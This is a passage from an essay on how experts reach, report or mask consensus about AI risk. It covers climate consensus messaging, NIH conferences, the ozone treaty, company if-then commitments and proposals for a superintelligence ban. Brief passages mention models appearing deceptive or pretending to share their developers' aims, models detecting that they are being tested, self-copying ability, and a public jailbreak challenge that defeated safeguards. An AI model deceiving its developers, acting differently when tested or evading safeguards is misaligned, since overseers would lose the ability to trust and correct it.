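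Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute accept that both the experts and the superforecasters may be wrong. They want published numbers as a reference point, so that people can state how far they differ and look for the reason. Without numbers, the sceptics and the concerned participants would both have called the risk "serious" and might never have noticed how far apart their estimates were. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Forecasters can also cite Schneider's argument about emissions scenarios, that officials who get no probabilities from experts will supply their own. For example, a government that decides to do nothing about AI risk has in effect judged it to be small.

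This is a good reason to ask the question, but a weaker reason to use the answer in a cost-benefit calculation. Suppose a safety rule would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and a government considers the rule worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rule passes easily on the tournament experts' forecast of 3%, which it would lower by 0.3 points, but fails on the superforecasters' 0.38%, which it would lower by only about 0.04 points. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* makes this kind of calculation. It treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for the risk of biological catastrophe, while warning that the two groups disagree substantially and may both be wrong. When the verdict on a policy depends on which group one believes, and their records are equally good, the calculation can't settle the dispute.

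Some experts would rather not give a number. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts whether advanced AI would cause human extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control by 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80%. Others thought it low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought far too little is known to make an estimate. Averaging the numbers leaves out this third group, though their view is also an expert opinion about the risk and is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

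## What speaking with one voice gains and hides

An average of forecasts leaves out the experts who decline to forecast. A panel that publishes a single agreed text can leave out much more, because readers don't learn who doubted which sentence. Panels accept this omission largely because they expect governments and the public to take a united message more seriously. Experiments on climate change only partly support that expectation. When people hear that scientists agree, their view of what scientists think changes a good deal, their own beliefs change slightly, and their support for action hardly changes.

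### Telling people that experts agree

*The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) proposed a model of how such messages work. In this model, a person who learns that nearly all climate scientists agree raises their estimate of the agreement, which is the "gateway" to the other changes. They then become more inclined to believe that the world is warming and that humans are the cause, and they worry more. These changes make them more willing to support action.

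Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach ran the largest American test, reported in *The Gateway Belief Model* (2019). They recruited 6,301 people to match the US population in age, education, politics and other respects. Half read that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused global warming was happening, and the other half sorted words. Everyone answered the same questions before and after, hidden among others about drunk driving and the Apple Watch. The average estimate of scientific agreement rose by 17 percentage points among those who read the message and by less than one point among the rest.

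Večkalov and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, gave a similar message to part of a sample of 10,527 people on six continents. The table shows the effects in both studies as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation.

| Outcome | United States | 27 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.88 | 0.47 |
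| Belief that the climate is warming or changing | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans are the cause | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.09 | 0.02 |

An effect of 0.88 means that if we pick one American who read the message and one who didn't, the reader's estimate of the agreement will have risen more about 73% of the time. The reader's support for action will have risen more about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a message with no effect. The 27-country study found weak evidence against any direct effect on support. Its participants came through social media, and two thirds had degrees. On average, participants already put the agreement at 85%, so they had less to learn than most people would. *The Gateway Belief Model* (2025), a replication in China with the same title as the American study, reports more encouraging results on support for action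 there.

The message did not drive sceptics away in either large study. Conservatives and people with little trust in climate scientists raised their estimates of the agreement more than others did, mostly because they had started lower.

Dan Kahan (2017) reanalysed the data from the original 2015 experiment and criticised its conclusions in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*. He found that the published before-and-after figures for belief, worry and support combined people who had read the message with people who had read about other things, such as a Star Wars cartoon. Once he separated the groups, their answers did not differ significantly, and support for action differed by only 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The statistical model had tested the message's effect only on people's estimates of scientific agreement, and the other links in the model were correlations. He also pointed out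 that people who have just read "97%" and are then asked for a percentage may be repeating the number.

van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2017), in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, replied that the message had influenced beliefs and that its effect on support was indirect. Kahan was right that the 2015 data did not establish this, but they could hardly have refuted it either. Only about 100 of the 1,104 participants were in the control group, too few to detect effects as small as those in the table. The 2019 study had over 3,000 people in each group and did find a difference on every outcome. So the effect on support is probably real in the United States, but it is very small, and it may not last. Kahan cites an experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov in which people's beliefs about human causation were back near their starting point six months after a similar message.

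### Messages about AI

Most people underestimated how much climate scientists agreed, and the climate messages worked by correcting that mistake. Experts have no comparable 97% agreement about loss of control of AI, and the public may not be underestimating their concern.

In AI Impacts' informal poll *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, members of the American public estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, behind even a control argument that AI might contribute a lot to music. A good explanation, offered by a reader of the results, is that the experts may have sounded reassuring. The text gave 5% as an example of their estimates, but the participants' median before reading anything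 was already 11%. With only about 45 people per argument, the ranking could also be chance.

Other experiments have tested warnings about AI without telling people how many experts share them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction reduces concern about bias or misinformation, as critics of the signed statements had claimed. They showed some of their 10,800 American and British participants headlines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits, and showed the others no headlines. Headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In one of the three experiments, they also seemed to make present harms look less serious, but that result did not recur in the next experiment. Participants considered present harms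 more likely than catastrophe throughout.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work at advocacy and policy groups, tested messages on 1,063 people and found existential risk the weakest of their themes. People who choose to attend an event on the subject may react differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at Harvard before and after a talk and discussion about a book that predicts human extinction from AI. The attendees' median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Among newcomers to the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, while 20% of self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. The survey had no control group, but the pattern fits the forecasting projects, in which people who knew the arguments well barely changed their estimates.

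These studies suggest that a unified expert statement on AI would probably have only a modest effect. On a forecast such as loss of control, a panel could claim near-unanimity only by misdescribing its field. Večkalov and colleagues also tried adding that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis. This had no further effect, and they suspect that 88% may not have been high enough to convince people.

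### Thirty-six years of consensus conferences

Between 1977 and 2013, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund most of the country's public medical research, held well over a hundred conferences meant to produce consensus on questions such as when to screen for a disease. For each conference, organisers chose a panel whose members had no prior commitments on the question. Specialists presented evidence for a day and a half, the panel drafted a statement that night, and on the third day it read the draft aloud, heard comments and met the press.

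Miriam Solomon, the sceptic of consensus discussed earlier, studied the programme in several papers and in her book *Making Medical Knowledge* (2015). The NIH had hoped to settle controversies, but she found that many conferences took place after researchers had already agreed. For example, clinical trials had persuaded the specialists by the time the ulcer conference endorsed antibiotics in 1994, ten years after Marshall infected himself. The panel told ordinary doctors, many of whom were still prescribing acid-reducing drugs, that the dispute was over.

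Solomon thinks the conferences got much of their authority from ritual. The neutral panel, the public hearing and the late-night drafting made the result look fair and hard-won, but they added no evidence and little new argument. Tired panelists who must agree by morning are also in a poor position to judge difficult research. In later years the NIH commissioned systematic reviews before the conferences, which improved the evidence but left the panel with less to contribute.

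The consensus process was not enough when the question was still open. In January 1997 a panel considered routine mammograms for women in their forties and decided that the evidence did not justify recommending them to everyone. The director of the National Cancer Institute publicly disagreed, the Senate voted 98 to 0 for a resolution in favour of screening, and by the end of March the institute was recommending it. The AI bodies' situation is closer to this case than to the ulcer conference. An official report can tell governments what specialists already agree on, such as that models' test scores have risen, but specialists do not agree about loss of control.

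### The geneticists and the safe dose

Experts sometimes hide disagreement for respectable reasons. In *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty describes a panel of geneticists that the US National Academy of Sciences convened in 1955, when people feared fallout from nuclear tests. The geneticists agreed that even small doses of radiation cause mutations, but they disagreed widely about how much harm a given dose would do to later generations. Some thought nobody could usefully estimate the harm.

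In 1956 they nevertheless recommended a single limit, an average of no more than 10 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure) to the reproductive organs from man-made sources before age 30. Beatty shows how the geneticists' concern for their credibility and authority shaped what they published. If they had made their disagreements public, others might have concluded that geneticists had nothing reliable to offer and set the limit without them.

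A regulator needs one limit, and people with different estimates can reasonably accept the same one. This is acceptance in Gilbert's sense, and it isn't dishonest. But readers of the recommendation could easily assume that the geneticists also agreed about the harm. If a reader who assumed this later had to decide whether 12 roentgens was much worse than 10, they would have been more confident than the experts were.

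In *Three criteria for consensus conferences* (2016), Jacob Stegenga argues that a conference that sets out to combine evidence should consider all the available evidence (*inclusivity*), judge it by several relevant standards (*evidential complexity*), and bring the participants' assessments of the hypothesis closer together (*constraint*). He finds that conferences can readily meet the first two criteria but have more trouble with the third. A panel under pressure to agree can produce wording that suggests its members' estimates have converged when they are as far apart as before.

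The Report does fairly well on the first two criteria, although companies hold some evidence that its writers can't see. It openly fails the third on loss of control, where it records opinions from "implausible" upwards. The UN Panel's text looks more constrained, but that may be due to the drafting rather than the evidence.

### Did seeking consensus bias the IPCC?

The climate scientist Judith Curry, with Peter Webster, argued in *Climate Change: No Consensus on Consensus* (2013) that the IPCC's search for consensus had biased the science it was supposed to assess. Once a group has announced a shared conclusion, its members have a reputation to protect, so they may look harder for supporting evidence than for contrary evidence and treat colleagues who raise doubts as opponents. Agreement is also weaker evidence when it comes from a process designed to produce it than when it arises independently.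 Curry and Webster wanted the IPCC to stop seeking consensus and instead set out the arguments and uncertainties on each side.

In 2011 they had also accused the IPCC of understating the uncertainty about what caused recent warming. Gabriele Hegerl and three other IPCC authors replied that the assessment had deliberately stated less confidence than the statistical studies gave, to allow for errors those studies might have missed. The history of climate sensitivity estimates also supports their defence of the IPCC, since a body determined to protect an earlier conclusion would hardly have stopped giving a best estimate in 2013. The critics who accuse scientists of leaning towards the least dramatic answer see the opposite bias to the one Curry fears.

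Curry is therefore more convincing about the incentives than about the result. Climate scientists had new temperature readings every year that could contradict a premature consensus. An AI panel that agreed too early about systems nobody has built would have far less evidence to correct it. Bommasani, who wants AI researchers to form a consensus, concedes that the IPCC's approach to consensus may play down extreme possibilities because people agree more easily on expected outcomes. He adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

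### Agreement with the dissent left in

Beatty and the political theorist Alfred Moore proposed a remedy in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010). They think a scientific group's conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the discussion behind it rather than from unanimity, and that discussion is better when a minority that the others can't dismiss keeps raising objections. At the end, the minority may still disagree but accept that the group heard its case properly, and agree to let the majority's position stand as the group's. Beatty and Moore call this *deliberative acceptance*. The group then publishes its position along with any remaining disagreement.

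A panel can make its text more credible by reporting how many of its members agree, as an invented example shows. Suppose a panel that insists on speaking with one voice publishes a joint text in 95% of cases when the claim is true and in 85% when it is false. A reader who initially thought the claim 50% likely should move only to about 53% on reading the text, because the panel would probably have published one even if the claim were false. Now suppose another panel reports how many members agree, and finds at least nine tenths in agreement in 80% of cases when the claim is true and in 20% when it is false. The same reader should move to 80% on learning that agreement was that high, and to 20% on learning that it was lower. The second panel will sometimes look divided, but its agreement is stronger evidence when it occurs.

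Opponents of publishing dissent worry about readers who aren't looking for the truth. In 2002 the political strategist Frank Luntz advised American Republicans to "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue in the debate". A published minority report would give such people an official document to quote. Journalists might also give two dissenters as much space as the other thirty-eight.

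The experiments give this worry some support. van der Linden and colleagues cite studies in which a consensus message persuaded people less once someone had contested it. In the first round of the AI Impacts poll, each argument for AI risk came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When the organisers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly on average. But some people may have lowered their estimates because they read a good counterargument, which would not be a reason to hide it.

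A report can leave out the few holdouts on the human causes of warming with little risk of misleading anyone, and giving them equal space would be much more misleading. Leaving out disagreement about loss of control is more misleading because that disagreement is a large part of what experts know about the state of their field. It is also risky to hide doubts. Seitz's charge that someone had removed doubts from the 1995 climate report did lasting damage even though Santer had followed the rules, and a panel that really had removed them would not have that defence.

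### A minority report on loss of control

The Report has little need of a minority report on whether future systems will escape control. It takes no joint position to dissent from, and it already describes the split, though not how many experts hold each view or why. A minority report would be more useful from the UN Panel, which states, without recording any disagreement, that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. If some of its 40 members think this exaggerates the danger or greatly understates it, people outside the Panel don't know.

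Richard Feynman's appendix to the report on the 1986 Challenger disaster shows what a separate statement can achieve. Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, threatened to take his name off the report unless it included his appendix on the shuttle's reliability. He wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ran from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, and that the higher figures came from working engineers and the lower ones from management. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, which made two losses in the programme's 135 flights. Feynman told readers how far apart the estimates were, who held them and why he trusted one group more, without disputing the commission's account of the accident. A sentence agreed between the engineers and the managers, perhaps that the risk was "low but serious", would have left all of this out.

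Whether a minority report on AI would paralyse governments depends partly on what they are deciding. Suppose 30 members of a panel put the risk of losing control at 5% and 10 put it at 0.1%. A government that gives them equal weight gets an average of about 3.8%. If it thinks a duty to report dangerous incidents is worth imposing at 1%, it will impose one with or without the dissent. If it would halt the training of new models only at 4% or more, it won't do so once it counts the dissent. That isn't paralysis, because without the dissent the government would have acted on a figure that a quarter of its advisers rejected. If the ten instead put the risk at 30%, the average would rise to about 11%, and a report that left them out would have encouraged the government to wait.

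A government that wants to delay can do so without a minority report. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition of the Report, which had none. Courts can publish dissenting opinions and still have their rulings obeyed because the law makes the majority's ruling binding. Governments don't have to follow a scientific panel, so a published dissent will weaken a panel's influence more than a court's. I expect some governments would misuse a dissent.

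The more serious dangers are inside the panel. A member who threatens to dissent gains bargaining power, and the others may weaken a sound finding to avoid the embarrassment of a public split. Members may also stay silent because their employer or government would dislike their views. Both problems shrink if dissent is routine and anonymous. The UN Panel could have its members vote privately on each main finding and print the result beneath it, with a few sentences of reasons from each minority. The result might show, for example, that 29 members accept the wording, 6 find it too strong and 5 find it too weak. Readers would then see a lone dissenter as one member in forty, and could tell whether "broad consensus" meant 38 members or 28.

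## Agreeing on tests and triggers instead of forecasts

People with opposed forecasts of AI might still agree on what to measure, which result would matter and what should follow. Similarly, two people who disagree about whether a river will flood can agree on where to put the gauge and the water level at which everyone leaves. Governments did something like this for the ozone layer in 1987, while scientists were still arguing about the evidence. AI companies have tried it since 2023, with less success.

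### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments were not yet ready to agree on restricting CFCs, and the Vienna Convention of 1985 committed them mainly to research. Two months later, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. No model had predicted this. Some scientists blamed chlorine, while others blamed air currents or solar activity.

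Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while research aircraft were still flying through the Antarctic ozone hole to find out which explanation for it was right. The first results, released two weeks later, pointed to chlorine. In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), the political scientist Karen Litfin writes that the negotiators had agreed to leave the hole out of their discussions because nobody could explain it. She thinks the hole still made them more willing to act as a precaution.

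The treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. No forecast implied exactly that figure. It was a compromise between the United States, which had proposed an eventual cut of 95%, and the European Community, which had at first wanted little more than a freeze. From 1990, expert panels had to review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. Two thirds of the parties could then tighten the limits on chemicals already listed if they accounted for at least half of total use, and the new limits bound the other parties too.

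In March 1988 an international panel concluded that chlorine from human sources was the main cause of the ozone hole, and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced within weeks that it would stop making them. In 1990 governments agreed to phase CFCs out by 2000, and two years later industrial countries brought the date forward to 1996. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives much of the credit to the panels on technology, where engineers from firms that used CFCs worked out what they could replace. Their reports persuaded governments that deeper cuts were feasible. Those cuts gave firms a reason to look for more substitutes, so the next report could go further.

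AI lacks most of the conditions that made this possible. The rival explanations of the ozone hole predicted different chemistry, so a season of flights could do much to decide between them, but nobody can take measurements from an AI system that doesn't exist yet. Firms could replace CFCs with other chemicals, whereas the obvious substitute for a more capable AI system is a less capable one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, while AI progress is fast and exponential. The UN Panel puts the doubling time for the length of tasks that agents can complete at 4.6 months. At that rate, the length would grow about 1,400-fold between two reviews four years apart. Finke therefore wants to reverse the order of the ozone treaties, so that governments restrict AI first and then work out when to relax the restrictions.

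### One commitment, step by step

An if-then commitment applies the idea of a trigger to a single danger. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) describes it as a developer's promise to have certain protections in place if an AI model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if those protections are not ready. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023, and he discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic.

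His main example is about chemical and biological weapons. The "if" is that a model's advice could give someone a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It must also keep the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal them. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even store it.

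Nobody can run the ideal test, in which volunteers would try to make and release a real weapon. Volunteers could work with a harmless substitute in a laboratory, but that is slow and expensive. Developers therefore mostly give the model easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. Because these tests are rough, Karnofsky suggests that developers act when results show a model nearing the trigger.

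He expects such a commitment to appeal both to people who think the capability is imminent and to people who think it may never arrive. For example, if the tests cost $10 million and the protections $1 billion, a sceptic who gives the capability a 1% chance of appearing expects the commitment to cost only $20 million. Someone who gives it a 50% chance expects a cost of $510 million, but the $1 billion is spent only if the danger turns out to be real, in which case the protections would be worth the money.

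The bargain depends on a test that both parties trust. If the test always detects the capability but also raises a false alarm 20% of the time when the capability is absent, the sceptic's expected cost rises to $218 million, and by the sceptic's estimate about 95% of alarms will be false. Their dispute then shifts from the forecast to the test.

This problem is hard to avoid with tests that are easier than the real task. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer biology questions may still be unable to guide a novice through building a weapon. Easy tests are therefore most useful while models are weak, and they become hard to interpret just as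 models approach the trigger.

### When models reached the thresholds

Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. The companies agreed quite widely on the *form* of a commitment.

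Anthropic originally pledged to pause if a model crossed a threshold before the protections were ready, but it dropped this pledge in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped the thresholds would create more consensus about AI risks, and that this had mostly not happened. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models come out before such studies finish. Anthropic had applied the stricter protections in May 2025 despite this uncertainty. The trigger therefore worked inside the company, but the uncertainty left Anthropic with a weak case for persuading governments and competitors to do the same.

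Competition was the other main reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive made the same point about rivals "blazing ahead". The new policy still promises a delay if Anthropic has a highly capable model, clearly leads the field and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises one if all its closest competitors have strong protections and Anthropic has not matched them. Both promises depend on knowing what competitors are doing, which companies try to keep secret.

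Williams and Freund point out that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so could trigger very expensive protections or a pause. The old policy already contained an escape clause, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They conclude that openly admitting the constraints is better than keeping a promise the company would not honour. But many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, had warned in 2024 that voluntary commitments would not in the long run stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

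On 1 September 2026, OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber attacks, the highest in its framework. It began a limited release two days later, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. Reuters reported that OpenAI had already paused internal work on Astra in August if the work did not meet stricter controls. Under its original 2023 framework, OpenAI would have stopped developing any model that still scored "critical" after safeguards, but in 2025 it replaced that rule with a requirement for safeguards during development. Crossing the threshold changed who could use Astra and how staff worked on it, but it did not prevent the model's release, and OpenAI itself decided whether its safeguards were enough.

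Companies can also move a threshold before a model reaches it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that people in 2020 would have chosen triggers such as AI appearing deceptive or pretending to share its developers' aims. It argues that companies should pause because models have now done such things. The objection has some force, but triggers chosen early can also be wrong. Anthropic originally treated a model's early ability to copy itself and survive independently as a reason for stricter protections, but in October 2024 it decided that this level of ability did not require them. It may have learned something or found the old threshold inconvenient, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

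### What rivals can sign together

Participants in the Singapore Consensus had to agree on less. It grew out of a meeting in April 2025, and Singapore AISI published the revised version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), in July. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. They agreed on research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. In 2026 they added a fourth area, making society more resilient to misuse and failures, because incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

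American and Chinese companies could sign this text partly because they give up little by signing. Singapore AISI describes shared research priorities as serving everyone at "little to no competitive cost" and calls the text a scientific consensus, not a policy document. Its priorities include tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and triggers need tests of this kind. They also include "practical thresholds" for unacceptable biological risk. The contributors thus agree that someone should find these thresholds, but they have not yet agreed on what they are.

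Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, in which AI spreads gradually, as electricity did. The researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the two groups together and drafted *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which the magazine Asterisk published in November 2025. The article defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply.

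| Subject | What they signed together | What they could not agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland give medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035; Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect it soon |
| Test scores | AI will match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years | How much this shows about replacing people at work |
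| Alignment | It is unsolved, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would still work on AI that is far more capable than people |
| Critical systems | Today's AI must not control them | Whether later systems could safely do so |
| Automated AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether such research would lead to an explosion of capabilities |
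| Oversight | Companies should be open about safety, admit independent auditors and protect whistleblowers | No difference stated |

Much of the argument falls outside what both sides have signed. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by Kokotajlo's side at the AI Futures Project, rejects six of Kapoor and Narayanan's theses, including the claims that progress in AI has strict speed limits and that controlling AI without aligning it is enough to reduce the risk.

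The joint text began at a two-day workshop in July 2025, where several participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. This helps explain why the forecasters' cruxes did so little to narrow the gap between them. If two views make similar predictions for the next few years, events in those years can't do much to show which is right. Agreement about the near future also makes joint action easier, because neither side has to win the argument about 2035 before supporting audits now. The group is still looking for measurements that would show early which future is coming.

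### Consensus as a legal trigger

The signed call for a ban on superintelligence makes scientific consensus on safety one condition for lifting the ban. It does not specify who would declare that consensus. The UN Panel could try, but it has not yet defined what it means by "broad consensus".

Governments could instead appoint a council of experts, an option Finke considers. They might ask it to compare the probability of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the restrictions. Experts' forecasts are so far apart that the council would probably either fail to agree or agree because of who was on it. Some governments would also weigh unemployment against catastrophe differently from the experts, and might refuse to let the experts decide for them. Alternatively, the council could judge whether researchers had solved a list of technical problems, much as mathematicians judge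 solutions to the Millennium Prize Problems. This is easier to check, but the listed problems might turn out not to be the important ones.

Evidence would also be hard to get, because a ban would prevent anyone from testing the systems in question. Experts would have to reason from weaker systems, and even a good result on those may not last. Finke describes a study in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected model, and none found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. A council that met between the two tests might have declared success.

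Requiring a large majority also gives a small minority a veto, so with experts this divided, the default policy largely decides the outcome. Suppose a council has 40 members and can end the ban only if 90% of them, or 36, agree. Any five members can keep the ban in place. If an eighth of the field believed that nobody should ever build superintelligence, a representative council would include five such people, and the ban would never end, whatever researchers discovered. If instead governments could restrict AI only after 90% of the council had called it dangerous, five sceptics could block every restriction.

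Using consensus as a trigger would also make it worse evidence. Miller's test is whether shared knowledge best explains experts' agreement. If that agreement would lift a ban on an industry, companies would have a strong reason to fund research and careers that lead towards it, while supporters of the ban would have a reason to withhold agreement even when the results are good. Finke expects both sides to work hard to influence whatever condition governments choose.

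Finke looked at earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons, climate and ozone, and found none with specific criteria for ending the agreement altogether. The proposed solution is a five-year limit on the computing power that developers may use to train a model. During that time, a new organisation would work out conditions for relaxing the limit, which the governments would have to approve. If the governments couldn't agree, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A government could also leave with four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as a country outside the agreement catching up.

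This is more workable than waiting for scientists to agree, because governments would decide and would have a deadline. But the limit would lapse by default, so a government that wanted it to end would only have to reject the organisation's conditions and then refuse an extension. Finke mentions a possible remedy, which is to let a subset of the governments approve the next phase. The ozone treaty's two-thirds rule worked similarly.

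### Who has to prove what

Scholefield and colleagues would avoid the need for consensus by letting a network of national AI safety institutes pause the development of large models when the risk is unacceptable. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as proof. Britain's institute has acknowledged that its tests can't certify a system as safe. Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests that would convince the public. Other researchers want developers to show that a model is safe, as makers of other hazardous products often must. As long as tests can't settle the question either way, the side that bears the burden of proof will usually lose.

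*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, argues that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can become a way to delay it, as it did for tobacco and fossil fuels. AI companies also control much of the evidence about their own systems. The paper therefore argues that governments should start with rules that produce evidence, such as requiring developers to register their models, report incidents and accept outside assessments. This partly resolves the Report's evidence dilemma, since governments would act early to learn more.

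Their opponents can reply that early rules may entrench mistakes. Proposals for an international limit on training illustrate the risk. Scholefield and colleagues found that suggested thresholds for regulation ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ computing operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. A treaty that set the wrong threshold could restrict harmless models for years or miss dangerous ones, and better algorithms would make any fixed threshold obsolete. Karnofsky also thought in 2024 that it was probably too early for governments to prescribe particular if-then commitments.

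The Montreal Protocol dealt with this problem by making its limits easy to revise but not letting any one party revise them alone. Company policies are also easy to revise, but a company can revise its own policy alone. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic had published three more versions of the policy it rewrote in February. A company that can revise its own thresholds can correct its mistakes, but it can also abandon a promise that has become expensive.

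Rules that only gather evidence are less risky whichever side is right. If a reporting duty proves pointless, developers lose some time and money, but nobody gives up a useful technology. Such rules also overlap with the openness and independent audits that Kokotajlo and Narayanan both endorsed, so governments could adopt them without first deciding which of the two is right about the next decade.
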